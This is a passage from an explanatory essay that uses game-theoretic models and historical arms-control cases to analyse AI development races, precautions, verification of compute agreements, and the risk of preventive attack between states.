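Suppose there are two teams, *e* is 1, and each knows the other's capability. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, it takes precautions of only 0.2, because if it took more, its rival could overtake it by cutting corners. The chance of disaster is then 80%. If the leader is ahead by 1 or more, it can take full precautions and still win. With less enmity, the rival has less reason to cut corners to win, and the leader's precautions rise to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

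A team that knows only its own capability can be careful if it is very capable, because it expects to win. Less capable teams cut corners, but they win only if their rivals are not very capable either. When *e* is 1 and *μ* is 4, there is a risk of disaster only if both teams' capabilities are below 2, which happens 25% of the time. If both capabilities are public instead, there is a risk whenever they are within 1 of each other, which happens 44% of the time.

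Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that don't know even their own capability, and thought in 2013 that AI developers were close to this position because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Their formulas for two teams give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
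| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the last row, publishing the capabilities makes the race safer. When *μ* is 1, neither team is capable enough to take full precautions if it knows nothing about its rival. If the capabilities are public, a team that sees it is ahead by at least 0.5 can take full precautions.

### When small leads decide the race

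The team with the highest score always wins in this model, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study races in which a small lead may matter more or less. In their version, which has two states, the chance that the state with the higher score wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × its lead in score)).

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. When *m* is 0, the winner is a matter of luck, and as *m* grows, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. We can also use the model to work out what two states do if both know that they are exactly equal. Each takes precautions of 2/(*m* × *e*), or full precautions if this is above 1. With *e* at 0.9, this gives:

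| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance that a lead of 0.2 wins | Risk of disaster between equals who know it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0% |
| 6 | 77% | 63% |
| 20 | 98% | 89% |

When states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover a large gap and compete less, or a small one and cut their precautions to get ahead. If luck plays a large part in the race, cutting precautions does little for a state's chances even when the gap is small, so the benefit of discovering a large gap outweighs the harm of discovering a small one. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck plays little part. In the example they plot, with *e* at 0.9 and *μ* at 1.44, the more dangerous of the two changes at *m* = 6.

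A decisive race alone does not make openness much more dangerous, though. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues apply when any lead is certain to win. With the same *e* and *μ*, they give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private. Openness adds much more risk when *μ* is larger, as in the first two rows of the earlier table.

Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one, because developers then know how to turn resources into progress. If they are right, a race to build larger versions of today's AI systems is more decisive than a search for an entirely new method, and publishing the rivals' capabilities is more likely to backfire in that race. They support their model with historical cases, but they chose the cases to illustrate it, so these are weak evidence.

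Openness may also be less dangerous if the companies make a deal that reduces what they lose by coming second. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a deal to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Every company pledges to give part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes, and the pledge takes effect only if all of them sign.

Suppose *e* is 1, one of two companies is ahead by 0.3, and both know it. Without a pledge, the leader takes precautions of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If each company has pledged half of the prize and values a donated dollar at 80% of a dollar it keeps, the leader's precautions rise to 0.54 and the chance of disaster falls to 46%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.3 to about 0.49, and its rival's from 0 to about 0.22.

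Bova and colleagues find that companies that have signed such a pledge rarely want to leave it after they learn each other's capabilities. But the pledge helps only if the companies believe the winner will pay, and a company that has won the race may be powerful enough to refuse.

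## Breaches that rivals cannot see

Two companies can know each other's strength, agree on a slower pace, and still doubt that the other will keep its word. This is Fearon's commitment problem. An agreement can fail because one side will later be strong enough to break it openly, or because one side could break it in secret and get well ahead before its rival noticed. Information can help with secret breaches, since a company has less to gain from cheating if it expects its rival to notice quickly.

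Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that when Amodei spoke in favour of a joint pause in January 2026, he added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The firms in that paper may keep racing because they learn too slowly that a rival has stopped. Under an agreement to slow down, the problem is that a firm may learn too slowly that its rival has started racing again.

### From seeing a breach to deterring one

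Monitoring deters a company from cheating only if someone observes what it is doing and recognises it as a breach. The rival then has to respond in a way that harms the company, and the company has to expect this before it decides whether to cheat.

Any of these steps can fail. Even an inspector inside a data centre may not be able to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work. A rival that detects a breach may be too unsure of the evidence to act on it, or may value the agreement too much to end it. A company may cheat even under good monitoring if it wrongly believes it has hidden the breach.

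*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this choice for states that might secretly build weapons. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much monitoring a deal needs. Suppose keeping a deal is worth 10 more to a company than having no deal. Cheating for a month lowers its payoff by 1 and has a 10% chance of producing a breakthrough, which is worth 40 more than having no deal. If its rival catches it before a breakthrough, the deal ends. If neither happens, the deal continues.

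If *t* is the chance of getting caught in a month without a breakthrough, cheating is worth

−1 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × (1 − *t*) × 10 = 12 − 9*t*.

Keeping the deal is worth 10, so the company does better to keep it if *t* is at least 22%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| Original example | 22% |
| The rival responds to only half of the breaches it detects | 44% |
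| The deal is worth 5 instead of 10 | 56% |
| The chance of a breakthrough is 20% | 63% |

Monitoring therefore has to be much better when cheating brings quick gains or when the rival is slow to act on what it learns, but it doesn't have to be perfect. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting a breach was. A rival that saw the breach immediately could respond just as it would have without a deal, so the cheater would be no better off than if there had never been one, and would lose the deal's benefits.

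### How long a breach can stay hidden

AI companies often have better systems internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* adds this gap to its model of two firms that can limit their pace to the speed of safety. In this version, a firm deploys each new capability after a fixed lag, *L*. Until then, the capability is invisible to the firm's rival and brings neither profit nor danger.

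A firm that has promised to pace can therefore race for a time *L* before its rival sees anything. If the rival then races too, both move at top speed, so the cheater keeps its lead of (1 − *g*)*L*.

Their Proposition 4 describes when pacing can last despite this temptation:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), pacing can't last, however short the lag.
- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and the hazard always stays below (1 − *g*)*α* no matter how far the firms get ahead of safety, pacing can last only if the lag is at most some length *L\**.
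- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last at any lag.

Below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer a race, so even perfect monitoring changes nothing. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is so great that a firm wouldn't gain from racing even if its rival never found out. Monitoring matters between the two cutoffs, where each firm paces as long as everything it sees is consistent with its rival pacing, and otherwise races.

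The longest lag that pacing can survive is the one at which cheating and pacing are worth the same:

*B*(*L\**) = *P*(0).

*P*(0) is the value of pacing forever and *B*(*L*) is the value of secretly starting to race when the lag is *L*. Both are in units of the firm's profit when its choice starts to affect its earnings.

Take the values from the earlier example (*α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2) and a constant hazard of 0.7, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0. Pacing is again worth 0.4. While the rival still paces, the cheater's profit grows at a rate of 1.5, but discounting and the hazard together reduce its value at a rate of 3.7, for a net decline of 2.2. Once the rival races too, the profit grows at only 1 and the net decline is 2.7. Adding up the two periods gives

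*B*(*L*) = (1 − exp(−2.2*L*))/2.2 + exp(−2.2*L*)/2.7 ≈ 0.455 − 0.084 exp(−2.2*L*).

With no lag, cheating is worth 0.370, the same as an open race. If the rival never noticed, it would be worth 0.455. The value of cheating reaches 0.4 at a lag of about 0.20, so *L\** is about 0.20. At a lag of 0.1, cheating is worth 0.387 and the firms can keep pacing. At a lag of 0.3, it is worth 0.411, and a firm that expects its rival to pace will cheat.

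| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

Firms can therefore tolerate slower monitoring when the danger is greater. Two firms that agree on a hazard of 0.9 can tolerate a monitoring lag about seven times as long as two firms that agree on 0.6.

The model's time unit is the time a firm at top speed needs to add one unit of capability. Fudenberg and Koh don't say how long that would take. If it took a year, a lag of 0.20 would be about ten weeks. If it took five years, the same lag would be about a year. But with a one-year unit, a discount rate of 3 would mean that a firm values a dollar of next year's profit at only five cents. The example shows how the tolerable lag depends on the danger, but not how long a lag real companies could tolerate.

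A short lag doesn't guarantee pacing either. In this version of the model, racing together is an equilibrium at every lag, because a firm that is level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down. The model also assumes hidden capabilities are harmless until a firm deploys them. If an AI system could cause a disaster before deployment, secret racing would be less attractive to the cheater, but the rival and the public would face a danger they didn't know about.

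### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections can reveal too much. An inspection has to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that its rival would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. When no inspection can do both, rivals cannot make a deal that depends on inspection.

Suppose the deal in the earlier example is also worth 10 more to the rival than no deal. Each 10-point increase in the percentage chance of detection requires inspectors to see more of the company's methods, and these secrets would be worth another 3 to the rival in a race. The rival then prefers the deal as long as the chance of detection is no more than 33%. The company keeps its word if the chance is at least 22%, so any level between 22% and 33% works. If the secrets revealed by each increase are worth 5 instead of 3,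 the rival will want to break the deal once the chance is above 20%, so no level works.

This differs from the inspection problem in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, where a country wants to prove its strength before a deal. Here, inspections are part of the deal and have to continue as long as it lasts, so secrets keep leaking.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. The office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the presidential palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspecting the office and the palaces would have shown the United States how his security worked, while it was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials mostly took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

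Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, and spies could easily see it under construction. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because factories could quickly switch from civilian planes to bombers. Britain's navy feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material were.

A better inspection method can sometimes detect breaches without exposing other secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile facilities at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty to eliminate both sides' land-based intermediate-range missiles gave inspectors much narrower access. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the site was banned, without revealing the technical details of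 permitted missiles.

These cases make it likely that the trade-off has blocked some agreements, but they don't show how often it was the deciding cause. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of military spending over two centuries, but some negotiations in which the parties feared spying might have failed anyway.

AI seems to be a hard case by their criteria. They expect the trade-off to be worse when a forbidden activity looks like a permitted one and when the evidence of compliance is kept with other secrets. The same chips can train a forbidden model or serve customers. The records that would show which they were doing may also contain the company's code, data and training methods, which its rivals most want to steal.

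### The test-ban talks of 1958–63

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had the same problem when they began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. They could detect atmospheric tests from a distance, but a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake on their instruments. The Americans and the British therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

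The Soviet government accepted that instruments might not be enough, but wanted each inspection to be voluntary. It regarded compulsory visits as a cover for espionage. The two sides later agreed in principle on a yearly quota of inspections but not on the number. By early 1963, the Americans wanted seven a year, while the Soviets would accept no more than three.

A difference of four inspections could be enough to prevent a treaty. Suppose there were 70 unexplained tremors in a year, five of them were secret tests, and the inspectors had to choose sites at random. Seven inspections would have a 42% chance of finding at least one test, and three would have a 20% chance. In the example with a 22% requirement, the deal would hold with seven inspections but not with three. The number 70 is only for illustration, and the real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

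The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where the United States and the Soviet Union could monitor each other without visiting the other's territory. It did not ban underground tests, and both countries continued them for decades.

It is hard to know how much of the Soviet resistance came from fear of spying and how much from a wish to keep testing. But in 1959 the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in Antarctica, where they couldn't expose military secrets on Soviet territory. This suggests it didn't object to inspection as such.

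### Counting chips and checking what they do

A treaty on AI could have a similar gap if it monitored large data centres but not smaller ones. Most proposals for verifying such a treaty focus on chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and they are easier to count than ideas or software. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the task into three parts: checking how known chips are used, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones.

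*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check known chips and look for undeclared ones. Three use hardware. The chips could keep records of their own work, devices attached to the network could copy the data passing between chips and check it against what the company declared, and sensors could measure how much power the chips use. Inspectors could also rerun parts of a declared training run to see whether they get the same result. The other three ways are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

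In their working paper, based on 18 expert interviews, they are optimistic that states could eventually make all six methods work. But they expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until the engineering improves substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, though they depend on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are.

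*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that secure mechanisms built into chips are at least two years away. It concludes that until they exist, tracking chips would require physical inspections, which governments may not accept.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that no state has adopted, would require such inspections. Cameras, sensors and inspectors would continuously monitor how the chips in declared facilities are used. The draft compares this to American slaughterhouses, which can operate only when government inspectors are present.

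New chips are easier to track because very few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print them. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be technically possible today to track every new AI chip from the factory, but their analysis leaves out legal and political obstacles.

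The hardest part is finding chips hidden before an agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip. A data centre that size usually has large cooling towers that look out of place beside a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. One classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none below.

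If a state is hiding a site, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips may escape detection. Researchers have traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest are also traceable, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

Whether a hidden site matters depends on the limit in the agreement. Four of the proposals that they compare would prohibit training runs above a certain number of operations, ranging from 10²⁴ in the draft treaty to 10²⁷ in two others. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's maximum, a secret run that reached the limit would take this long:

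| Limit (operations) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Under the highest limit on training operations, a state would need a very large hidden site to break the agreement in less than a year, but under the lowest it could do so in a month with a site too small for satellites to recognise. As training methods improve, a dangerous model needs fewer operations, so the limit has to fall and breaches become harder to detect.

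Finding a breach also isn't enough to deter one. Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify what should happen after someone detects a violation. Under the draft treaty, the governing council could switch off chips remotely if it couldn't verify that they were being used legally. This would make the response much faster, but the mechanisms for it still have to be developed, and it wouldn't work on hidden chips that lack them.

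### Inspectors who report only a verdict

Counting chips can miss a company that makes its models much better without using more computing power. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by tracking internal progress before a model is deployed. In the example with a hazard of 0.7, reducing the lag from 0.3 to 0.1 would make pacing possible, but reducing it from 0.6 to 0.3 would not.

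The lag ends only when the rival learns what the evaluator has seen. An evaluator who notices a breach on the first day but must wait for a quarterly report to disclose it does little to deter it. Fudenberg and Koh mention METR as the kind of organisation that could do this work. In May 2026, METR published a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally, but assessing risk is a different task from quickly telling a competitor about a breach.

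An evaluator who tells the rival only whether the company is complying could, in principle, avoid the trade-off between transparency and security. Coe and Vaynman consider this option but note that both sides have to trust the evaluator. The rival may suspect that the evaluator would cover up a breach, and the company may fear that spies will obtain what the evaluator sees, as American intelligence reportedly did with the United Nations inspections in Iraq.

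Software could do part of the evaluator's job. Baker and colleagues propose analysing chip and sensor records on small computing clusters that both sides have physically secured. An AI system on such a cluster could read a company's code and training records, compare them with the agreed limit, and send out only a yes or no. The missile-factory sensor worked on the same principle but only had to recognise a physical object.

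| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Researchers have tested them on known data centres | A way to recognise small or disguised sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Earlier uses in other fields | Evidence that they would expose a determined state |
| Records kept by chips | Some security features are already common | Protection against a state that controls the chips |
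| Network devices and power sensors | Designs, and perhaps some suitable equipment | Tested devices and reliable analysis |
| Embedded evaluators | A pilot risk assessment by METR | Proof that rivals would get fast reports and believe them |
| AI inspection with only a verdict | Proposals for secure clusters | The clusters, and an inspector that both sides trust |

An AI inspector would also have to verify that the records are genuine. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem. Each side would need to make sure that the other hadn't tampered with the inspector, and there would have to be limits on what a rival could ask it. A single yes or no reveals very little, but the answers to thousands of well-chosen questions could reveal a training method.

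False alarms may be harder to deal with. A weekly check that wrongly reports a breach 1% of the time has a 41% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. If the rival responds to every alarm by racing, the agreement probably won't last long, and a company that expects this has less reason to comply. But ignoring the first alarm would give a cheater more time. A wrongly accused company could clear its name by letting people examine the evidence behind the alarm, but that would reveal the secrets the system was meant to protect.

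## Agreements that a shift in power would break

Inspectors are of little use against a party that will soon be strong enough to break an agreement openly. If one side is visibly getting stronger, everyone can see that it will want better terms later. The other side may then prefer a contest now, while it still has a good chance of winning. Full information therefore does not solve this part of Fearon's commitment problem.

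### A promise about tomorrow

Suppose A and B have one unit to divide today and another tomorrow. Each day they can agree on a division or fight. A fight today settles the division for both days, and each side loses 0.1 units whoever wins. A would win with probability 0.8 today but only 0.3 tomorrow, and both sides know all of this.

If they fight today, A can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5, and B can expect 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. Together they would get 1.8 of the 2 units, so both would do better under some peaceful divisions, such as 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

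For A to get 1.6, B would have to give A everything today and another 0.6 tomorrow. But tomorrow A can expect only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from a fight, so it will accept 0.2, and B will have no reason to offer more. The most B can credibly promise A is therefore 1 + 0.2 = 1.2.

| Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A fights today | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| A division that both prefer to fighting | 1.6 | 0.4 |
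| The most that B can credibly leave A | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A foresees this and fights. To prevent the fight, B would promise to give A 0.6 tomorrow, and might mean it, but when tomorrow came B would gain 0.4 by breaking the promise. More information about B can't help, because A already knows exactly how strong B will be.

This assumes that B names the terms tomorrow. If A named them instead, it could get 0.4, because B expects 0.6 from a fight. A's total would then be 1.4, still less than 1.5.

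### How large and how fast the shift has to be

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for this kind of failure. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the least the rising side can count on grows by more than a fight would destroy for both sides together. B can count on 0.3 if it fights today and 0.6 if it fights tomorrow, a rise of 0.3, while a fight destroys only 0.2.

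If each side lost 0.2 by fighting, or 0.4 in total, a deal would become possible, because A would expect 1.4 from fighting today and could get as much as 1.5 from peace. But B would have to leave A most of what the two sides save by not fighting tomorrow, and B may not do that if it sets the terms.

To see why speed matters, suppose the division goes on every year without end, and each side values a year's unit at 90% of the one before. The whole future is then worth 10, and a fight settles all of it at a cost of 0.1 to each side. With a 0.8 chance of winning, A expects 7.9 from fighting. If *p* is its chance next year, and B will then hold it to what it could get by fighting, A does better to wait when

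1 + 0.9 × (10*p* − 0.1) ≥ 7.9.

This means *p* must be at least about 0.777, so A will tolerate a fall of about 2.3 percentage points in the first year. It can tolerate somewhat larger falls as it gets weaker, so its chance could drop peacefully from 0.8 to 0.3 over about twelve years. In return, B would have to let A have nearly everything during that time. The more A cares about the distant future, the slower the shift has to be.

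### Surprise, concessions and the cost of staying at peace

A state can also attack because striking first gives it an advantage, even if neither side is getting stronger. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller explains that a preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later, while a preemptive attacker wants to strike before its opponent does.

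Suppose two equal states dispute a prize worth 1, whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.7, and fighting costs each 0.1. Each expects 0.6 from attacking first, and no division of the prize can give both that much. If attacking first raised the chance of winning only to 0.55, each would expect 0.45, so both would do better by splitting the prize evenly. States can therefore remove this motive by making their forces harder to destroy in a surprise attack. That would not remove the motive of a state that wants to attack now because it fears it will be much weaker in five years.

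Powell sees both as versions of the same problem, along with a third in which a concession itself shifts the balance of power. The third matters for a deal on AI because computing power is both something to bargain over and a source of strength. A company that gives up its lead to join a pacing agreement will have less to bargain with when the others ask for new terms, so it may refuse the agreement even if it could easily bear the immediate loss.

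Peace can also be so expensive that both sides would rather fight, even if the balance of power never changes. Suppose two equal states divide one unit a year for ten years, and a war would settle the division for good at a cost of 1 to each. Each expects 4 from war and 5 from peace. But if each must spend 0.15 a year on weapons to deter the other, peace is worth only 3.5. They could save the money by disarming together, but neither can count on the other to stay disarmed.

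A long agreement on AI would have running costs of this kind, such as inspections, security and the products companies don't build. Information technology can help reduce these costs. If better monitoring cut the states' yearly cost from 0.15 to 0.05, peace would be worth 4.5 to each, and neither would want a war.

### The case for striking before a rival builds superintelligence

Oscar Delaney applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*. He thinks a country that builds superintelligence alone is more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would leave other countries unable to constrain it. It could then break any earlier promise with impunity. Other countries would know this in advance and might attack while they still could.

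Delaney points out that other countries couldn't accept a superintelligence without a guarantee that its owner would share the benefits and leave them alone. With that guarantee, they would find accepting it much more attractive than risking a nuclear war.

In the two-day example, suppose B's AI project might give it a decisive advantage by tomorrow, leaving A with nothing. If it doesn't, A still has a 0.8 chance of winning, and B has to leave A at least 0.7. A does better to wait if the chance that B gains the advantage is below about 29%. Delaney's estimate is well above 29%. One of his readers, who says he spent some time on the question, puts the chance below 10%, in which case A would wait.

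The 29% also depends on how well an attack would go. If A had only a 60% chance of winning today, it would wait even if B had a 79% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. An attack that risks nuclear war could do A so much harm that A would never choose it. Sabotage would do A less harm, so it is the more plausible form of preventive attack.

People in policy circles are already discussing such attacks. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes a report by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, on what the United States could do if China were about to build AGI first. His options include cyberattacks, sabotage and, most dangerously, missile strikes. *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". Each government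 now has some reason to wonder what the other would do, though the report doesn't show that the US government would order such a strike.

### Reasons to expect a smaller or slower shift

Fearon himself doubts that AI would change the balance between nuclear powers much. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he points out that North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To escape this deterrence, a state with AGI would have to destroy nearly all of its opponent's nuclear weapons at once or keep nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Either operation would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could test it beforehand. The opponent could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or smuggle bombs into the other country.

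If Fearon is right, A can still do B terrible harm tomorrow, so B can't take everything. But this threat protects only countries with secure nuclear forces. Fearon also concedes that states might respond to better AI by changing their nuclear forces in dangerous ways, and that AGI could help a country seize less vital territory.

The shift may also be slow. Fearon expects delays between an AI system's ideas and their military use, because people still have to build factories, produce weapons and train with them. Mueller assumes that countries would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely into their economies and armed forces, and adds that China might be content to let the United States go first and then copy what works. Another of Delaney's readers expects the change to look more like the gradual military adoption of computers than the arrival of nuclear weapons.

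A would-be attacker also needs to know when to strike. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that there is no obvious threshold for attacking, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war. If each month makes the rival only slightly stronger, its opponents may keep waiting until an attack is no longer worthwhile.

These are good reasons to doubt that a sudden, decisive shift is coming, but a government that expects one could still attack its rival to prevent it, even if the shift was never going to happen. Mueller thinks beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how quickly it is really approaching.

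### When a better forecast brings the fight forward

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash of RAND, an American research organisation, examines what would push states towards such an attack. Discussing their work, Clark (2025) concludes in *Import AI 430* that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He sees a dilemma for government advisers, because it seems crazy not to tell leaders what AI may soon do, but telling them could make an attack more likely.

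In the example that runs for years, suppose A's chance of winning will fall from 0.8 to 0.3 all at once, but nobody knows when. If the chance of the fall is 4% in any one year, A does better to wait, because B can give it enough each year to make up for the risk. This works up to a yearly chance of about 4.7%. Now suppose both sides learn from a much better forecast that the shift will come next year. Waiting is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2.9 ≈ 3.6 to A, while fighting is still worth 7.9, so A attacks, which it would not have done while the timing was uncertain.

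Making the forecast common knowledge wouldn't help, because B still couldn't bind itself to the agreement. An early forecast is less dangerous than a late one if the two sides use the time to find a way to bind B. If they don't, A knows how long it can wait before attacking.

Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in the same volume as Fearon and Mueller. She thinks the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI in which states misjudge their rivals, and that a faster and more open race could be more stable. This is plausible where states exaggerate the threat from their rivals. If state A would attack when it sees a 50% chance of B gaining a decisive advantage, but not when it sees a 10% chance, a better forecast prevents an attack by lowering A's estimate from 50% to 10%, but causes one by raising it from 10% to 50%.

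Leaving leaders uncertain isn't safe either. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI could make pressure for preventive action especially strong, or discourage leaders from taking great risks while the size and timing of the danger are unclear.

### Shifting power in the laboratory

The political scientist Kai Quek tested both of Fearon's main explanations in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015). People bargained for money in laboratory games designed to separate the effect of a commitment problem from that of private information. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference to how often people fought.

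The experiment supports the idea that people fight over a foreseeable shift in power even when they know the facts. It doesn't show that private information is harmless when power is stable, since Quek's comparison was made "in the shadow of shifting power". A difference that isn't statistically significant may also still be real. The players stood to lose only a few dollars, but Quek argues that the theories depend on the relative size of the payoffs, which a laboratory can reproduce, rather than their absolute size.

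He also compared the results with Japan's decision to start the Pacific War. By late 1941 Japan was running down its oil reserves under an American embargo, while the United States was building a much larger navy, so Japanese leaders could expect to be weaker if they waited.

In a later experiment on bargaining while power shifts, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high fighting costs almost eliminated preventive wars, but only if the rising side made a large enough offer in the first stage. This roughly fits Powell's condition, since higher fighting costs leave more room for a deal and the declining side wants as much as possible before it weakens. It also suggests that a rising power can help prevent war without a binding promise by making a generous offer early.

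### Ways to bind the stronger side

In the two-day example, A will keep the peace if it gets everything today and can count on 0.5 tomorrow. B would gain 0.3 by giving A only 0.2 tomorrow, so a penalty of slightly more than 0.3 would hold B to the deal. Someone must still be able to impose that penalty after B has become stronger. A state that breaks a treaty usually risks losing trade and military cooperation, but Delaney argues that a decisive advantage would make it immune to those losses. More information about the breach wouldn't help, because B would be breaking the deal openly.

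B could instead hand over a hostage, meaning something it would lose if it broke its word. It might leave money worth more than 0.3 under A's control, or build some of its data centres on A's territory. A needs some information about what the hostage is worth to B, but the larger problem is that B might seize it back or learn to do without it.

Shared control would prevent the shift itself. If both countries ran the leading AI project together, or each could veto its largest training runs, neither would gain a decisive advantage from it. This depends heavily on information, because each would have to be sure the other had no secret project. Delaney suggests building AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others. A rival would then need proof that the AI would refuse and that its owner couldn't retrain it to comply. He also hopes that lie detection could show whether leaders mean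 to keep a treaty. But even leaders who are sincere when they sign, or their successors, could abandon it once their country is stronger.

If power shifts more slowly, in small enough steps, the two sides need no binding promise about the distant future, but they must measure each other's progress and respond before the gap grows. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes one version, in which the United States and China increase their capabilities slowly together, and each threatens to sabotage the other's attempt to get superintelligence alone. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that a state that built superintelligence before it was attacked could no longer be stopped. Monitoring that reveals a dangerous lead too late for the other side to respond could make such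 a balance worse.

A country can also make a shift matter less without its rival's help. RAND's 2026 strategy, AGI Rideout, would have the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' new military uses of AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. If B's lead tomorrow would reduce A's chance of winning only from 0.8 to 0.65, A would get 1.55 by waiting and 1.5 by fighting, so A would do better to wait even without a promise from B.

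## Stakes that are hard to divide

In the bargaining examples so far, the two sides could divide a prize in any proportion. If they can't divide it, there may be no peaceful outcome that both prefer to a contest. This is Fearon's third explanation for war, and it seems to fit AI if only one company or state can be the first to build superintelligence.

Suppose A and B dispute an indivisible prize worth 1. A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3, so both would prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. But A can only get 0 or 1. Each side would rather fight than get nothing, so they fight.

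Fearon doubts that many disputes are like this, because states can usually pay each other. If A takes the prize and gives B something else worth 0.4, both are better off than if they had fought. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Two sides can also link one dispute to another, so that each gets its way on one. Or they can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

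In practice, compromises over such stakes often seem out of reach. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon supposes that nobody suggested the candidates take turns. He attributes this more to custom and domestic politics than to the nature of the prize. Nationalism, for example, made it harder for governments to trade land as rulers had in the seventeenth century.

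### The loser's promise

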